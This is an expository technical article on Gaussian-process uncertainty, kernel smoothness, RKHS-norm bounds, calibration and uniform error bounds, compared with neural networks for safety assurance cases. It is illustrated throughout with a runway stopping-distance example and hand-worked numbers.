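# Uncertainty and smoothness guarantees for safety: Gaussian processes compared with neural networks

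## What does a safety argument need from a model's predictions?

Gaussian processes and neural networks both learn a function from inputs with known outputs, then use it to predict the outputs for inputs nobody has measured. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions and shifts the probability towards functions that fit the data, so its prediction at any input is also a probability distribution. Developers now use learned models in cars and medical diagnosis, where somebody has to argue that the system is acceptably safe before it is used. That argument has to cover inputs that no test included, so it depends on what can be guaranteed about the model's predictions away from its data.

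### A stopping-distance model

A model might predict how much runway a jet needs to land and stop, given the depth of water on the surface. *Deep learning models for aircraft landing safety assessment*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, aims to predict landing distance from flight data with a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements one time step at a time.

Pilots without better data from the manufacturer can estimate landing distance from a table published by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The table gives multipliers for the distance in which test pilots stopped on a dry runway. For a turbojet with reverse thrust, *Aircraft Landing Performance and Runway Excursion Mitigation* (2023) lists a multiplier of 2.2 on a smooth wet runway and 2.9 once the water is deeper than 3 millimetres. If the test pilots stopped in 3,000 feet, the table gives 6,600 feet at a depth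 of 2.9 millimetres and 8,700 feet at 3.1 millimetres.

Real runways show no such jump. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, examined 11 landings between 2008 and 2022 in which an aircraft ran off the end of a wet runway. NTSB's *Accounting for the Progressive Decrease in Runway Friction Associated with Increasing Rainfall* (2026) concludes that friction falls progressively as water deepens, both below and above 3 millimetres. In 10 of the 11 cases, the tyres had less grip than the official method gives for a wet runway. These cases show that the official value can be dangerously high, but not how often it is too high, because the sample included only landings that had already gone wrong, and operational errors such as excessive speed contributed to all of them.

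In the next example, a learned model replaces the table, and a sensor measures water depth, which airports seldom do. The numbers from here on are invented. Test landings averaged 5,600 feet in 1 millimetre of water and 6,600 feet in 3 millimetres, and the model reproduces both averages. The runway is 7,000 feet long. Nobody has tested 2 millimetres, or anything deeper than 3. For those depths, an engineer needs to know how wrong the prediction may be and how fast it can change between tested points.

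The *Lipschitz constant* of a function measures the speed of change: it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that the function can show. Suppose the true average distance has a Lipschitz constant of 600 feet per millimetre. At 2 millimetres it must then lie within 600 feet of both tested averages, which leaves the range from 6,000 to 6,200 feet. With a constant of 1,000 the range widens to 5,600 to 6,600. With no known limit, the test landings leave the value at 2 millimetres completely open. At 6 millimetres even the limit of 600 allows anything from 4,800 to 8,400 feet. (Nobody expects deeper water to shorten a landing, but the limit alone doesn't rule it out.)

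Let L be the constant of the true function, M the constant of the model, e the model's error at the nearest tested depth, and d the distance to that depth. Over that distance, the true value can change by at most L × d and the model's prediction by at most M × d. In the worst case they change in opposite directions, so the error is at most e + (L + M) × d. If e is 50 feet, both constants are 600 feet per millimetre and d is 1 millimetre, this bound is 1,250 feet. An engineer can in principle compute a bound on M from the software, but L depends on the tyres, water and asphalt and cannot be found by inspecting the model.

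A bound on M allows a *certificate*, meaning a proven statement about the deployed model. Suppose the model predicts 6,100 feet at a depth of 2 millimetres and M is 600 feet per millimetre. The depth must then change by at least 1.5 millimetres before the prediction can reach 7,000 feet. The verdict "this runway is long enough" therefore holds for all of the infinitely many measured depths from 0.5 to 3.5 millimetres, without further tests. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will actually stop on the runway.

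### Putting numbers on doubt

Landings at the same depth need different distances, so the engineer can't work out the chance of an overrun from a single predicted distance. A *predictive distribution* is the probability distribution that a model gives for the output at a given input, instead of a single value. At 3 millimetres it might be a bell curve centred on 6,600 feet with a standard deviation of 200 feet. The end of a 7,000-foot runway is then two standard deviations above the mean, so the probability that a landing needs more than 7,000 feet is about 2.3 percent, or one in 44.

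The width of such a curve has two sources. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Some pilots touch down later than others, so the 200 feet of scatter remain even after a thousand landings. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the true function, and more data can reduce it. Nobody has landed at a depth of 6 millimetres, so the engineer might be unsure of the average there by a standard deviation of 880 feet. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, giving a total standard deviation of about 900 feet. After a hundred landings at that depth, the uncertainty about the average falls to roughly 20 feet (200 divided by the square root of 100), while the scatter stays at 200.

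Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model class and features. For instance, tyre wear and rubber deposits affect grip on a wet runway. Their effect looks like chance if they aren't recorded, but a model given both as inputs could learn to predict part of the 200 feet. A safety argument that calls some uncertainty "irreducible" should therefore name the inputs it assumes.

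An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the model was trained on. In July 2016 an Embraer jet overran the runway at Sugar Land, Texas, in rain of 4.2 to 6.0 inches per hour, which the NTSB puts at 14 to 20 times the threshold for "heavy" rain. "Heavy" is the strongest term for rain in US aviation weather reports, so a crew gets the same description for that storm as for one just over the threshold. This storm would be far out of distribution for a model trained on ordinary wet landings, and a good predictive distribution would be very wide for it.

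Two measures compare a model's stated uncertainty with actual outcomes. *Calibration* is how closely the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the landings it gives a 10 percent chance of running past 7,000 feet will do so. *Coverage* is the share of the model's intervals that contain the true outcome. If the model gives an interval for each of 1,000 landing distances and 900 of the actual distances fall inside their intervals, coverage is 90 percent.

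All of this evidence goes into an *assurance case*. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) starts from the standard notion of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. An assurance case extends the idea to properties other than safety. The argument can be pictured as a tree. The claim at the top is that the aircraft will stop on the runway in up to 3 millimetres of water, with a risk below some agreed figure. The branches make narrower claims about the depth sensor, the model and the fallback when the model is unsure, and each branch ends in evidence such as test records or a certificate. Evidence for one claim about a model is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

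### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that the stopping-distance model is "reliable" might mean any of these:

- The prediction is stable: a small change in the input changes it only a little.
- The prediction is correct: it matches what the aircraft does.
- The stated probability is right on average: the model is calibrated.
- The stated probability is right for this input: under exactly these conditions, the event happens as often as stated.

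Rueß and Burton define stability precisely, calling a network locally resilient at an input if its output stays equal or similar for every other input within a small distance ε. A model that predicts 6,000 feet at every water depth passes this test everywhere, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it would be lethal on a flooded runway. Correct predictions at the tested depths don't establish safety either, because a curve can run exactly through 5,600 feet at 1 millimetre and 6,600 feet at 3 millimetres but dip to 4,000 feet in between.

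A model can be stable, accurate and calibrated and still give the wrong probability for some inputs. Suppose a model takes the runway surface, grooved or smooth, and the water depth, and outputs the probability that a landing takes more than 7,000 feet. Grooves help water drain away, so suppose that at a depth of 3 millimetres the true probability is 2 percent on grooved runways and 18 percent on smooth ones. Suppose also that half of all landings are on each surface, and that the trained model outputs 10 percent for both.

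At this depth the model's output doesn't depend on the runway surface, and it can vary as gradually with depth as anyone likes, so the model is stable. If the engineer reads every probability of running long below one half as "will stop in time", the answer is right for 90 percent of landings, and knowing the true probabilities would not improve a yes-or-no answer. The model is also perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10 percent of the landings marked 10 percent run long. Yet 10 percent is wrong for every one of these landings, since it is five times the true probability on grooved runways and little more than half the true probability on smooth ones.

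A calibrated classifier's scores can differ from the true probabilities, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls it a common confusion to treat the two as the same. Write Q for the true probability at an input and S for the model's score. Calibration requires only that, for each score S, the average of Q over all inputs with that score equals S. Individual values of Q can still lie above or below that average. The paper constructs a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, but whose score differs from Q at every input.

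*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes the same gap in terms of groups. A model can group inputs in any way and still be calibrated, as long as its output for each group is the group's true average, so it can ignore part of its input. The extra error from grouping unlike cases together is called the *grouping loss*. Data can give a lower bound on this loss, but the upper bound that a safety argument needs is difficult to establish. An engineer who thinks to split the landing records by surface will find the 2 and the 18 percent. But ten yes-or-no properties of a landing already make 1,024 groups, so a thousand records average fewer than one per group.

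An airline that cares only about its yearly total of long landings can use the model's 10 percent, because the errors cancel over the fleet. They stop cancelling when the mix of runways changes. If every flight moves to smooth runways, the model still outputs 10 percent, while 18 percent of landings run long. The average also doesn't help a crew decide about one landing. If the rule is to divert above 12 percent, no crew using this model diverts, although half the landings should have been diverted. Intervals have the same weakness. They can have 90 percent coverage overall even if they contain the outcomes of all 900 shallow-water landings and none of the 100 deep-water landings.

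A fair objection to requiring the right probability at each input is that there may be no single right number. Any given landing happens once, so its probability depends on which similar landings it is grouped with. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) connects this choice of group to what philosophers call the reference class problem. In the example, 10 percent would have been exactly right given the depth if nobody had recorded the surface, and it becomes wrong only when the surface counts as part of the input. The claim that a probability is right therefore makes sense relative to a stated list of inputs, and an assurance case that relies on it has to defend the list as well as the model.

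A Gaussian process gives a predictive distribution at every input. Its kernel, the function that specifies how strongly outputs at two inputs should be related, determines how smoothly its predictions vary. The kernel encodes a prior belief about the true function, much as the 600 feet per millimetre did for the runway, and if that belief is wrong, the error bars can be wrong too. Conventional neural networks lack reliable uncertainty estimates, as Gillis and Trappenberg put it, and can be highly confident far from their training data. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022) illustrates this failure. Engineers may still be able to obtain some guarantees for a network by changing its design or training, or by checking it afterwards.

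## How does a Gaussian process make predictions, and why are they smooth?

A Gaussian process treats the output at each input x as a random number, F(x). By definition, the outputs at any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Two functions determine this distribution. The mean function m(x) gives the expected output at each input before any data are collected. The *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, so k(x, x) is the variance at x. For the runway, an engineer could take m from a rough formula for landing distance. A sensible kernel would make the average distances at 2.0 and 2.1 millimetres of water almost certain to be close, while the average at 1 millimetre would provide little information about the average at 10.

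A function of two inputs can serve as a kernel only if it never produces a negative variance. A weighted sum of outputs, c₁F(x₁) + … + cₙF(xₙ), has a variance equal to the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs, so this sum must be zero or above for every choice of inputs and weights. A function that meets this condition is called positive definite, and any positive definite kernel gives a valid Gaussian process with any mean function (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*).

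A very common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The amplitude a is the standard deviation of the output before any data. The *length scale* ℓ sets the distance over which outputs stay related. The correlation between two outputs is 0.61 when their inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. According to the field's standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), a random function with this kernel and zero mean crosses zero going upward once every 2πℓ on average, or about every 6.3 length scales.

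### From data to a prediction

The data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with measured outputs y₁, …, yₙ. Each measurement equals the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². To keep the formulas short, let the mean function be zero (otherwise, subtract it from the data first and add it back at the end). The measurements and the unknown value F(x) are jointly Gaussian, and fixing some members of a Gaussian family at their observed values leaves a Gaussian distribution for the rest. This new distribution is the *posterior*, and its mean μ(x) and variance s²(x) are:

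μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measured outputs. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and σ²I adds the noise variance to its diagonal. The list k(x) holds the kernel values between the new input and each training input, so it shows how relevant each measurement is to the prediction. Two measurements at almost the same input contain almost the same information, and the matrix inverse keeps the model from counting it twice.

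The product (K + σ²I)⁻¹y is a list of n weights, α₁ to αₙ, which don't depend on x. The prediction is therefore μ(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ). With a squared-exponential kernel, this is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centered at each training input and multiplied by that input's weight, which can be negative.

The variance formula starts from the prior variance k(x, x) and subtracts the part that the data explain. The measured values y don't appear in the formula, so as long as the kernel parameters and the noise variance stay fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the measurements are taken. An engineer can therefore compute the error bars before running any tests and choose the test inputs that will narrow them most.

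### Two measurements, worked by hand

Take a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and length scale 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and two measurements: 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 2. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−2), or 0.135. The matrix K + σ²I then has 1.01 in both diagonal places and 0.135 in the other two, and its inverse has 1.008 on the diagonal and −0.135 off it. Multiplying this inverse by the measurements gives the weights:

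α₁ = 1.008 × 1 − 0.135 × 0.5 = 0.941

α₂ = −0.135 × 1 + 1.008 × 0.5 = 0.369

At x = 1, halfway between the measurements, both kernel values are exp(−½), or 0.607. The mean is 0.607 × (0.941 + 0.369) = 0.79. For the variance, the four entries of the inverse add up to 1.746, so the data explain 0.607² × 1.746 = 0.642 of the prior variance of 1. That leaves 0.358, a standard deviation of 0.60. The same steps at other inputs give:

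| Input x | Mean | Standard deviation of the function | Standard deviation of a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third column shows the epistemic part, which is uncertainty about the function. The last column adds the aleatoric part, the noise variance of 0.01, so it describes the full predictive distribution for the next measurement. At x = 0 the two parts are about equal, because a single measurement with a noise of 0.1 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 in the function. At x = 1 nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

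At x = 5, three length scales from the nearest measurement, the prediction has returned to the prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Far from the data, the uncertainty rises to the amplitude and no further, so the prediction is the same at x = 5,000. If the true function climbs to 50 there, the standard deviation will still be 1.

The variance formula does not contain y, so the measured values do not affect the predicted uncertainty. If the second measurement changes from 0.5 to 5, which is five standard deviations from the prior mean, the predicted mean at x = 1 rises from 0.79 to 3.18, but the standard deviation there stays at 0.60. Kanagawa and colleagues point out that intervals built this way will generally not have their stated coverage unless the true function is a draw from the chosen prior, so the kernel has to be chosen using the measured values.

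### Smooth on average, smooth in each draw, smooth in the mean

People who call Gaussian processes smooth can mean different things, and a single quantity helps to separate them. The *kernel distance* between two inputs is

d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′))

For a process with mean zero, d is the root-mean-square difference between F(x) and F(x′), which is the square root of the squared difference averaged over all the functions the prior allows. A process is continuous in mean square if d shrinks to zero as the inputs approach each other. It is differentiable in mean square if the slope between two inputs converges, in the same average sense, as the gap between them closes. Rasmussen and Williams explain that for a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs, its shape near zero difference determines whether the process has each of these properties.

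An average over functions can hide what each function does. Imagine a runway where grip drops suddenly at some depth between 0 and 1, and every depth in that range is equally likely to be the one. The chance that the drop lies between two given depths equals the gap between them, so the mean-square difference goes to zero with the gap, and the process is continuous in mean square. Yet every single function in it has a jump. (This process isn't Gaussian. A Gaussian process with exactly the same mean and kernel exists, and its functions have no jumps. A covariance alone can't distinguish the two, so here the assumption that everything is Gaussian is what rules out the jump.)

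A safety argument usually depends on the second sense of smoothness, the regularity of the individual functions that the prior allows, since the true function is supposed to be one of them. This regularity depends heavily on the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel, the functions have derivatives of every order. The Matérn family of kernels has a parameter ν that sets the roughness, and the process has k mean-square derivatives exactly when ν is greater than k. At ν = ½, the Matérn kernel becomes the exponential kernel, exp(−r/ℓ) for inputs a distance r apart, and its functions are continuous but jagged at every scale. As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

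| Kernel, amplitude 1 | Mean-square derivatives | Largest kernel distance at separation r |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Matérn, ν = ½) | none | √(2r/ℓ) |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 1 | 1.73 r/ℓ |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 2 | 1.29 r/ℓ |
| Squared-exponential | all orders | r/ℓ |

The bounds in the last column follow from the kernel formulas. For the exponential kernel, the kernel distance grows like the square root of the step, which is infinitely steep at zero. A step of 0.01 length scales gives a distance of 0.14. In the other rows, the distance grows at most in proportion to the step.

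Even the smoothest kernel puts no hard limit on the slope of the true function. Before any data are observed, the slope of a squared-exponential process with amplitude 1 and length scale 1 is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 at any given input, so about one function in 22 has a slope steeper than 2 there. The prior makes steep slopes improbable, whereas the runway example assumed a Lipschitz constant of 600 feet per millimetre, a slope that the true curve could never exceed.

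The posterior mean is smooth in a third sense. It is a finite sum of kernel bumps, one centered on each measurement, so it has every derivative that the bumps have. With the exponential kernel, each bump has a sharp point at its center, so the mean has a kink at each measurement and is smooth in between. The functions it averages over are jagged everywhere, so a plot of the mean looks smoother than functions drawn from the posterior.

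The kernel also affects the predicted mean and standard deviation. Suppose we replace the squared-exponential kernel in the two-point example with the exponential one. Both kernels happen to equal exp(−2) at a distance of 2, so the matrix and the weights stay the same, and only k(x) changes. At x = 1 the mean falls from 0.79 to 0.48 and the standard deviation rises from 0.60 to 0.87. The two measurements now provide much less information about the midpoint, because a rough function can vary more between them.

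Which of these assumptions is reasonable depends on what is being modelled. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers the smoothness of the squared-exponential kernel unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. They also write that, with a finite, noisy sample, it is probably very hard to tell ν = 7/2 from any larger value, including the infinitely smooth limit. An engineer who claims that a function has ten derivatives is therefore relying on physics or convenience, because no realistic number of test landings would show it.

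### How fast can the prediction change?

Unlike the true function, the posterior mean has a hard limit. It comes from the *RKHS norm*, which measures how complex a function is relative to a given kernel. Every positive definite kernel k has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, which contains all finite sums of the form f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ) and the limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖f‖² of a finite sum is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. Kanagawa and colleagues show that for a Matérn kernel, the squared norm is, within constant factors, the sum of the squared sizes of the function and its derivatives, up to an order that depends on ν and the number of input variables. A large or wiggly function therefore has a large norm, and a function with a jump has no finite norm.

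The space also has an inner product ⟨f, g⟩, which works like the dot product of two arrows. Its key feature, the reproducing property, is that the value of a function at x equals its inner product with the bump centred on x, written k(·, x). The limit on the rate of change takes two steps from there. First, the difference between two values is also an inner product:

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩

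Second, the inner product of two arrows is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The length of f is its norm. The squared length of the second arrow works out as k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′), which is the square of the kernel distance. Hence:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ × d(x, x′)

In the worked example, the squared norm of the posterior mean is 0.941² + 0.369² + 2 × 0.941 × 0.369 × 0.135 = 1.115, so the norm is 1.06. As the table shows, the kernel distance for this kernel is at most the ordinary distance between the inputs, so the mean can change by at most 1.06 per unit of input anywhere on the line. This bound is nearly twice the mean's steepest actual slope, which is about 0.58, near x = −1. But an engineer can compute the bound with a few multiplications, without searching over inputs. It is M in the runway example, the constant that describes the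 model.

The kernel determines the distance d, but this constant, the norm, also depends on the measurements. The bound loosens when neighbouring measurements disagree. A shorter length scale also loosens it, because the same step then covers more kernel distance.

The error bars obey a similar rule, and the proof is even shorter. Write F(x) as F(x′) plus the difference F(x) − F(x′). The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Given the data, then, s(x) is at most s(x′) plus the standard deviation of the difference. Before any data that last quantity is exactly the kernel distance, and data can't increase the variance of a Gaussian quantity. Swapping the two inputs gives the same limit in the other direction, so

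|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Kanagawa and colleagues give a geometric picture that leads to the same result. They show that, for measurements without noise, s(x) is the distance from the bump centred on x to the closest function built from the bumps at the training inputs. Those training bumps stay fixed as x changes, so s(x) can't change by more than the distance the bump at x moves.

In the example, the standard deviation s can change by at most 1 per unit of input. From x = 0 to x = 1 it rises by 0.50, which is below the limit of 0.89 set by the kernel distance between those inputs. Suppose a system hands control to a human whenever s exceeds 0.5. If s is 0.2 at some input, the system keeps control at every input within 0.3 of it, so sensor noise smaller than that can't trigger a handover. The upper edge of a two-standard-deviation band, μ + 2s, can change by at most 3.06 per unit, because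 μ can change by at most 1.06 and 2s by at most 2. Certifying that a Gaussian process is robust to deliberately altered inputs also requires bounds over whole regions of inputs.

None of these inequalities limits the true function, and the first can't apply to it if the true function is a draw from the prior. Kanagawa and colleagues review a classical theorem that when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the kernels in the table, a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside it with probability one. A calculation that they warn is a heuristic and not a proof suggests why. A random function can be written as an infinite sum of basic waves with independent random coefficients, scaled so that each wave adds 1 on average to the squared norm. The first m waves then have an expected squared norm of m, which grows without limit as more waves are added. Scampicchio, Arcari and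 colleagues (2025) also note in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that the posterior mean belongs to the RKHS, while the functions it averages over do not. Bounds on a Gaussian process's error that assume the true function has a finite RKHS norm therefore make a different assumption than the prior does.

### Fitting the kernel to the data

So far the length scale, the amplitude and the noise variance were given. In practice engineers usually estimate them from the data by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model assigned to the measurements before seeing them. Its logarithm has a closed form:

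log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term falls when the kernel fits the measurements badly. The second, which contains the determinant of the matrix, falls when the kernel is flexible enough to spread its probability over many possible data sets. The last term is constant. A good length scale balances the first two.

For the two measurements in the example, the log marginal likelihood is −2.40 at a length scale of 1 and reaches its maximum, about −1.91, at a length scale of roughly 4. An automatic fit that varies only the length scale would choose that value. At a length scale of 10 the log marginal likelihood falls to −2.81, because the model gives low probability to outputs as different as 1 and 0.5 at inputs this close together. Increasing the length scale from 1 to about 4 barely changes the mean at x = 1, from 0.79 to 0.77, but reduces the standard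 deviation from 0.60 to 0.085.

The error bar has become seven times narrower on very weak evidence. A difference of 0.49 in the logarithm means that the measurements are only 1.6 times as probable under a length scale of 4 as under a length scale of 1. Two measurements are too few to distinguish the two length scales, but the formula for s²(x) treats whichever one is used as certain. With hundreds of well-spread measurements the problem usually shrinks, though it can return for any input that varies little in the data.

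Scampicchio and colleagues add that the function to optimise can have several local optima, so a gradient-based search may return different parameters from different starting points. Both difficulties can be addressed by drawing many plausible parameter values by random sampling (Markov chain Monte Carlo) and averaging the predictions over them, though this takes more computation. In the example, that average would include length scales near 1 as well as near 4, and the error bar at x = 1 would widen again.

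### The cost of exact answers

Both formulas require the inverse of an n-by-n matrix or, in practice, an equivalent factorisation. The standard method takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, because it works through the n columns and updates up to n² entries for each. Ten times as much data therefore takes a thousand times as long. On a machine that sustains a trillion operations per second, 10,000 measurements take a third of a second, 100,000 take five and a half minutes, and a million take almost four days. Each step of the search for the best length scale repeats the whole computation, so a hundred steps on a million measurements would take more than a year. Memory is also a limit, because at 8 bytes per number the full matrix fills 80 gigabytes for 100,000 measurements and 8 terabytes for a million.

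Iterative solvers avoid the factorisation because they need only products of the matrix with a list of numbers. Many graphics processors can share this work without storing the full matrix. In 2019 researchers used this approach to train a Gaussian process on more than a million points in under two hours, with no approximation beyond the solver's tolerance. Sparse Gaussian processes instead change the model, summarising the data through a smaller set of m representative inputs. This reduces the work to about n × m² operations, which takes one second on the machine above for a million measurements and m = 1,000. Some versions process the data in small batches, so the work per step doesn't depend on n.

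For a safety argument, the difference between these routes matters more than their speed. The inequalities above hold for the exact posterior. An approximate posterior has its own mean and error bars, so an assurance case has to either show how far they can differ from the exact ones or argue about the approximate model directly.

### Why images are hard

Kernels like the squared-exponential measure similarity by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, which works well for water depth but badly for pixels. For example, a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values 0 and 1, might show vertical stripes one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 10,000 pixels, so the shifted image is at a distance of 100 from the original, the largest possible. A blank grey image is only 50 away, so the kernel assigns it a higher similarity to the original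 than it assigns to the shifted stripes.

The opposite failure is worse for safety. If a distant pedestrian occupies a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, removing the pedestrian moves the image a distance of at most 5. With a length scale of 20, the kernel gives the two images a correlation of 0.97, which makes nearly equal outputs likely. The smoothness guarantee still holds, even though the output should change when the pedestrian is removed.

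A Gaussian process needs many more measurements to reduce its uncertainty when it has many inputs. For noise-free measurements on an even grid, Kanagawa and colleagues give the rate at which the posterior standard deviation shrinks as the number of measurements, n, grows. For a Matérn kernel, it falls in proportion to n to the power −ν/D, where D is the number of input variables. With ν = 5/2, halving the standard deviation takes about 1.3 times as many measurements for one input, 16 times as many for 10 inputs, and about a trillion times as many for 100 inputs. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all pixel patterns, so a kernel designed for that part would need fewer measurements than these figures suggest, but the plain kernels aren't designed for it. Engineers therefore often use a neural network to turn the image into a short list of features and apply the kernel to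 those. Small changes in the image then lead to small changes in the output only if the network turns them into small changes in the features.

### A smooth model and a smooth world

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls a Gaussian process "nearly unbeatable" as a regression tool when the relationship between input and output is fairly smooth and the noise is fairly low. The kernel only assumes this smoothness, however, and whether the relationship is actually smooth depends on the tyres and asphalt.

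A true function that equals 1 for every input below 1 and 0.5 from there on would pass exactly through both measurements in the worked example. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the posterior mean changes by about 0.007, well within its certified limit of 0.021, while the true function drops by 0.5. The two measurements don't contain enough information to reveal this drop, so no method of fitting the kernel to them would have found it.

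Measurements close to a jump do reveal it, but a model with fixed parameters will largely smooth it away. With the same kernel and noise, if measurements at two inputs only 0.1 apart read 1 and −1, the posterior mean at those inputs is 0.33 and −0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.08 at each. The model attributes two thirds of each reading to noise, although that is nearly seven times the noise standard deviation. The RKHS norm of the posterior mean rises to 6.7, which loosens the certified limit on its slope, but the error bars are as narrow as if the readings had agreed. Refitting would probably shorten the length scale or raise the noise variance. Both parameters apply to all inputs alike, so the predictions would also become more uncertain where the function changes slowly.

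Kanagawa and colleagues explain that a smoother kernel can give smaller posterior standard deviations but raises the risk that the true function is rougher than the model assumes. An engineer can therefore get narrower error bars without collecting any data, by choosing a smoother kernel. Justifying that choice requires knowing how the system responds to each input. The NTSB's finding that friction falls progressively as water deepens is evidence for a smooth kernel over water depth. No such evidence could support a smooth kernel across the change from grooved to ungrooved runways, because the surface changes abruptly when the aircraft flies to a different airport.

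## When do a Gaussian process's error bars contain the truth?

A band of two standard deviations around the posterior mean has two interpretations. The *Bayesian* interpretation assumes that the true function is a random draw from the prior. If so, the posterior is exactly right, and the interval at any one input contains the true value about 95 percent of the time, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. The *frequentist* interpretation treats the true function as fixed and only the measurement noise as random. The interval must then contain that function's value in most repetitions of the same experiment.

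The two readings can disagree completely. In the two-point example, the measurements are 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 2. At x = 1 the posterior mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.60, so the interval runs from −0.40 to 1.99. Suppose the true function matches the measurements at x = 0 and x = 2 but equals −1 at x = 1. Repeating both measurements with fresh noise typically moves the mean at x = 1 by less than 0.1, so the interval misses the true value practically every time. A Bayesian can correctly reply that functions this far from the mean make up only about 0.3 percent of the posterior, but that doesn't help an engineer whose system is one of them.

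A safety argument also tends to require that the intervals contain the true values at every input at once. If 20 inputs lie many length scales from each other and from the data, their values are almost independent under the prior. Each interval has a 95.4 percent chance of containing the true value, so the chance that all 20 do is only about 0.954 to the power 20, or 39 percent. A *uniform error bound* is a band that, with a stated probability, contains the true function at all inputs simultaneously.

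Frequentist uniform bounds usually assume that the true function's RKHS norm (its complexity as measured by the kernel) is at most some known number B. Bayesian bounds instead assume that the function is drawn from the prior, and such a function generally has an infinite norm because its finer details shrink too slowly. A proof under one assumption therefore doesn't automatically hold under the other, so an engineer has to decide which one to defend.

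### How wide must the band be?

The common frequentist bounds have the form μ(x) ± β s(x), where μ is the posterior mean, s the posterior standard deviation and β a multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, trace this form to Srinivas and colleagues, who proved a version for bounded noise in 2010. Chowdhury and Gopalan followed in 2017 with smaller constants and a wider class of noise:

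β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here δ is the allowed probability that the function leaves the band at any point. The noise must be *sub-Gaussian* with scale R, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation R. Any noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in size qualifies. The maximum information gain, γ, is the most that any choice of the same number of measurement points could reveal about the function. It is hard to compute, and using it in place of the information gained from the actual measurements widens the band.

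Fiedler and colleagues instead recommend a β that depends on the actual data, which they derive from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/σ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/σ²) / δ))

K is again the table of kernel values between the measured inputs, and σ² is the noise variance in the model. (The paper prints this formula without the square root over the determinant, but its next line is correct only with it, and Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, include it.)

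In the two-point example, let R = σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1.5. The determinant is 101² − 13.5², or about 10,018, and its square root is about 100. Dividing by δ gives 2,002, whose logarithm is 7.60. Doubling that gives 15.2, whose square root is 3.9, and adding B gives β = 5.4. At x = 1 the half-width of the band is 5.4 × 0.60 = 3.2, compared with 1.2 for the two-standard-deviation rule.

A band from −2.4 to 4.0 is useless here, because with an amplitude of 1 the norm bound alone keeps the function between −1.5 and 1.5 everywhere. (By the reproducing property, its absolute value at x is at most B√k(x, x).) The band is more useful at x = 0, where its half-width is 0.54, so the function must be at least 0.45 there.

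The band at x = 1 is wide because β multiplies the whole standard deviation by a term for noise, although nearly all the uncertainty there comes from missing data. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, bound the two sources separately. Their first term is B times the standard deviation with the effect of noise removed, which is 1.5 × 0.593 = 0.89 at x = 1. Their second term limits how far noise can shift the prediction. Each measurement has a weight of 0.53 in the prediction at x = 1, so noise that never exceeds 0.1 can shift it by at most 0.11. The two terms add up to 1.0, less than a third of the 3.2 obtained with β, and this bound is certain to hold under these assumptions.

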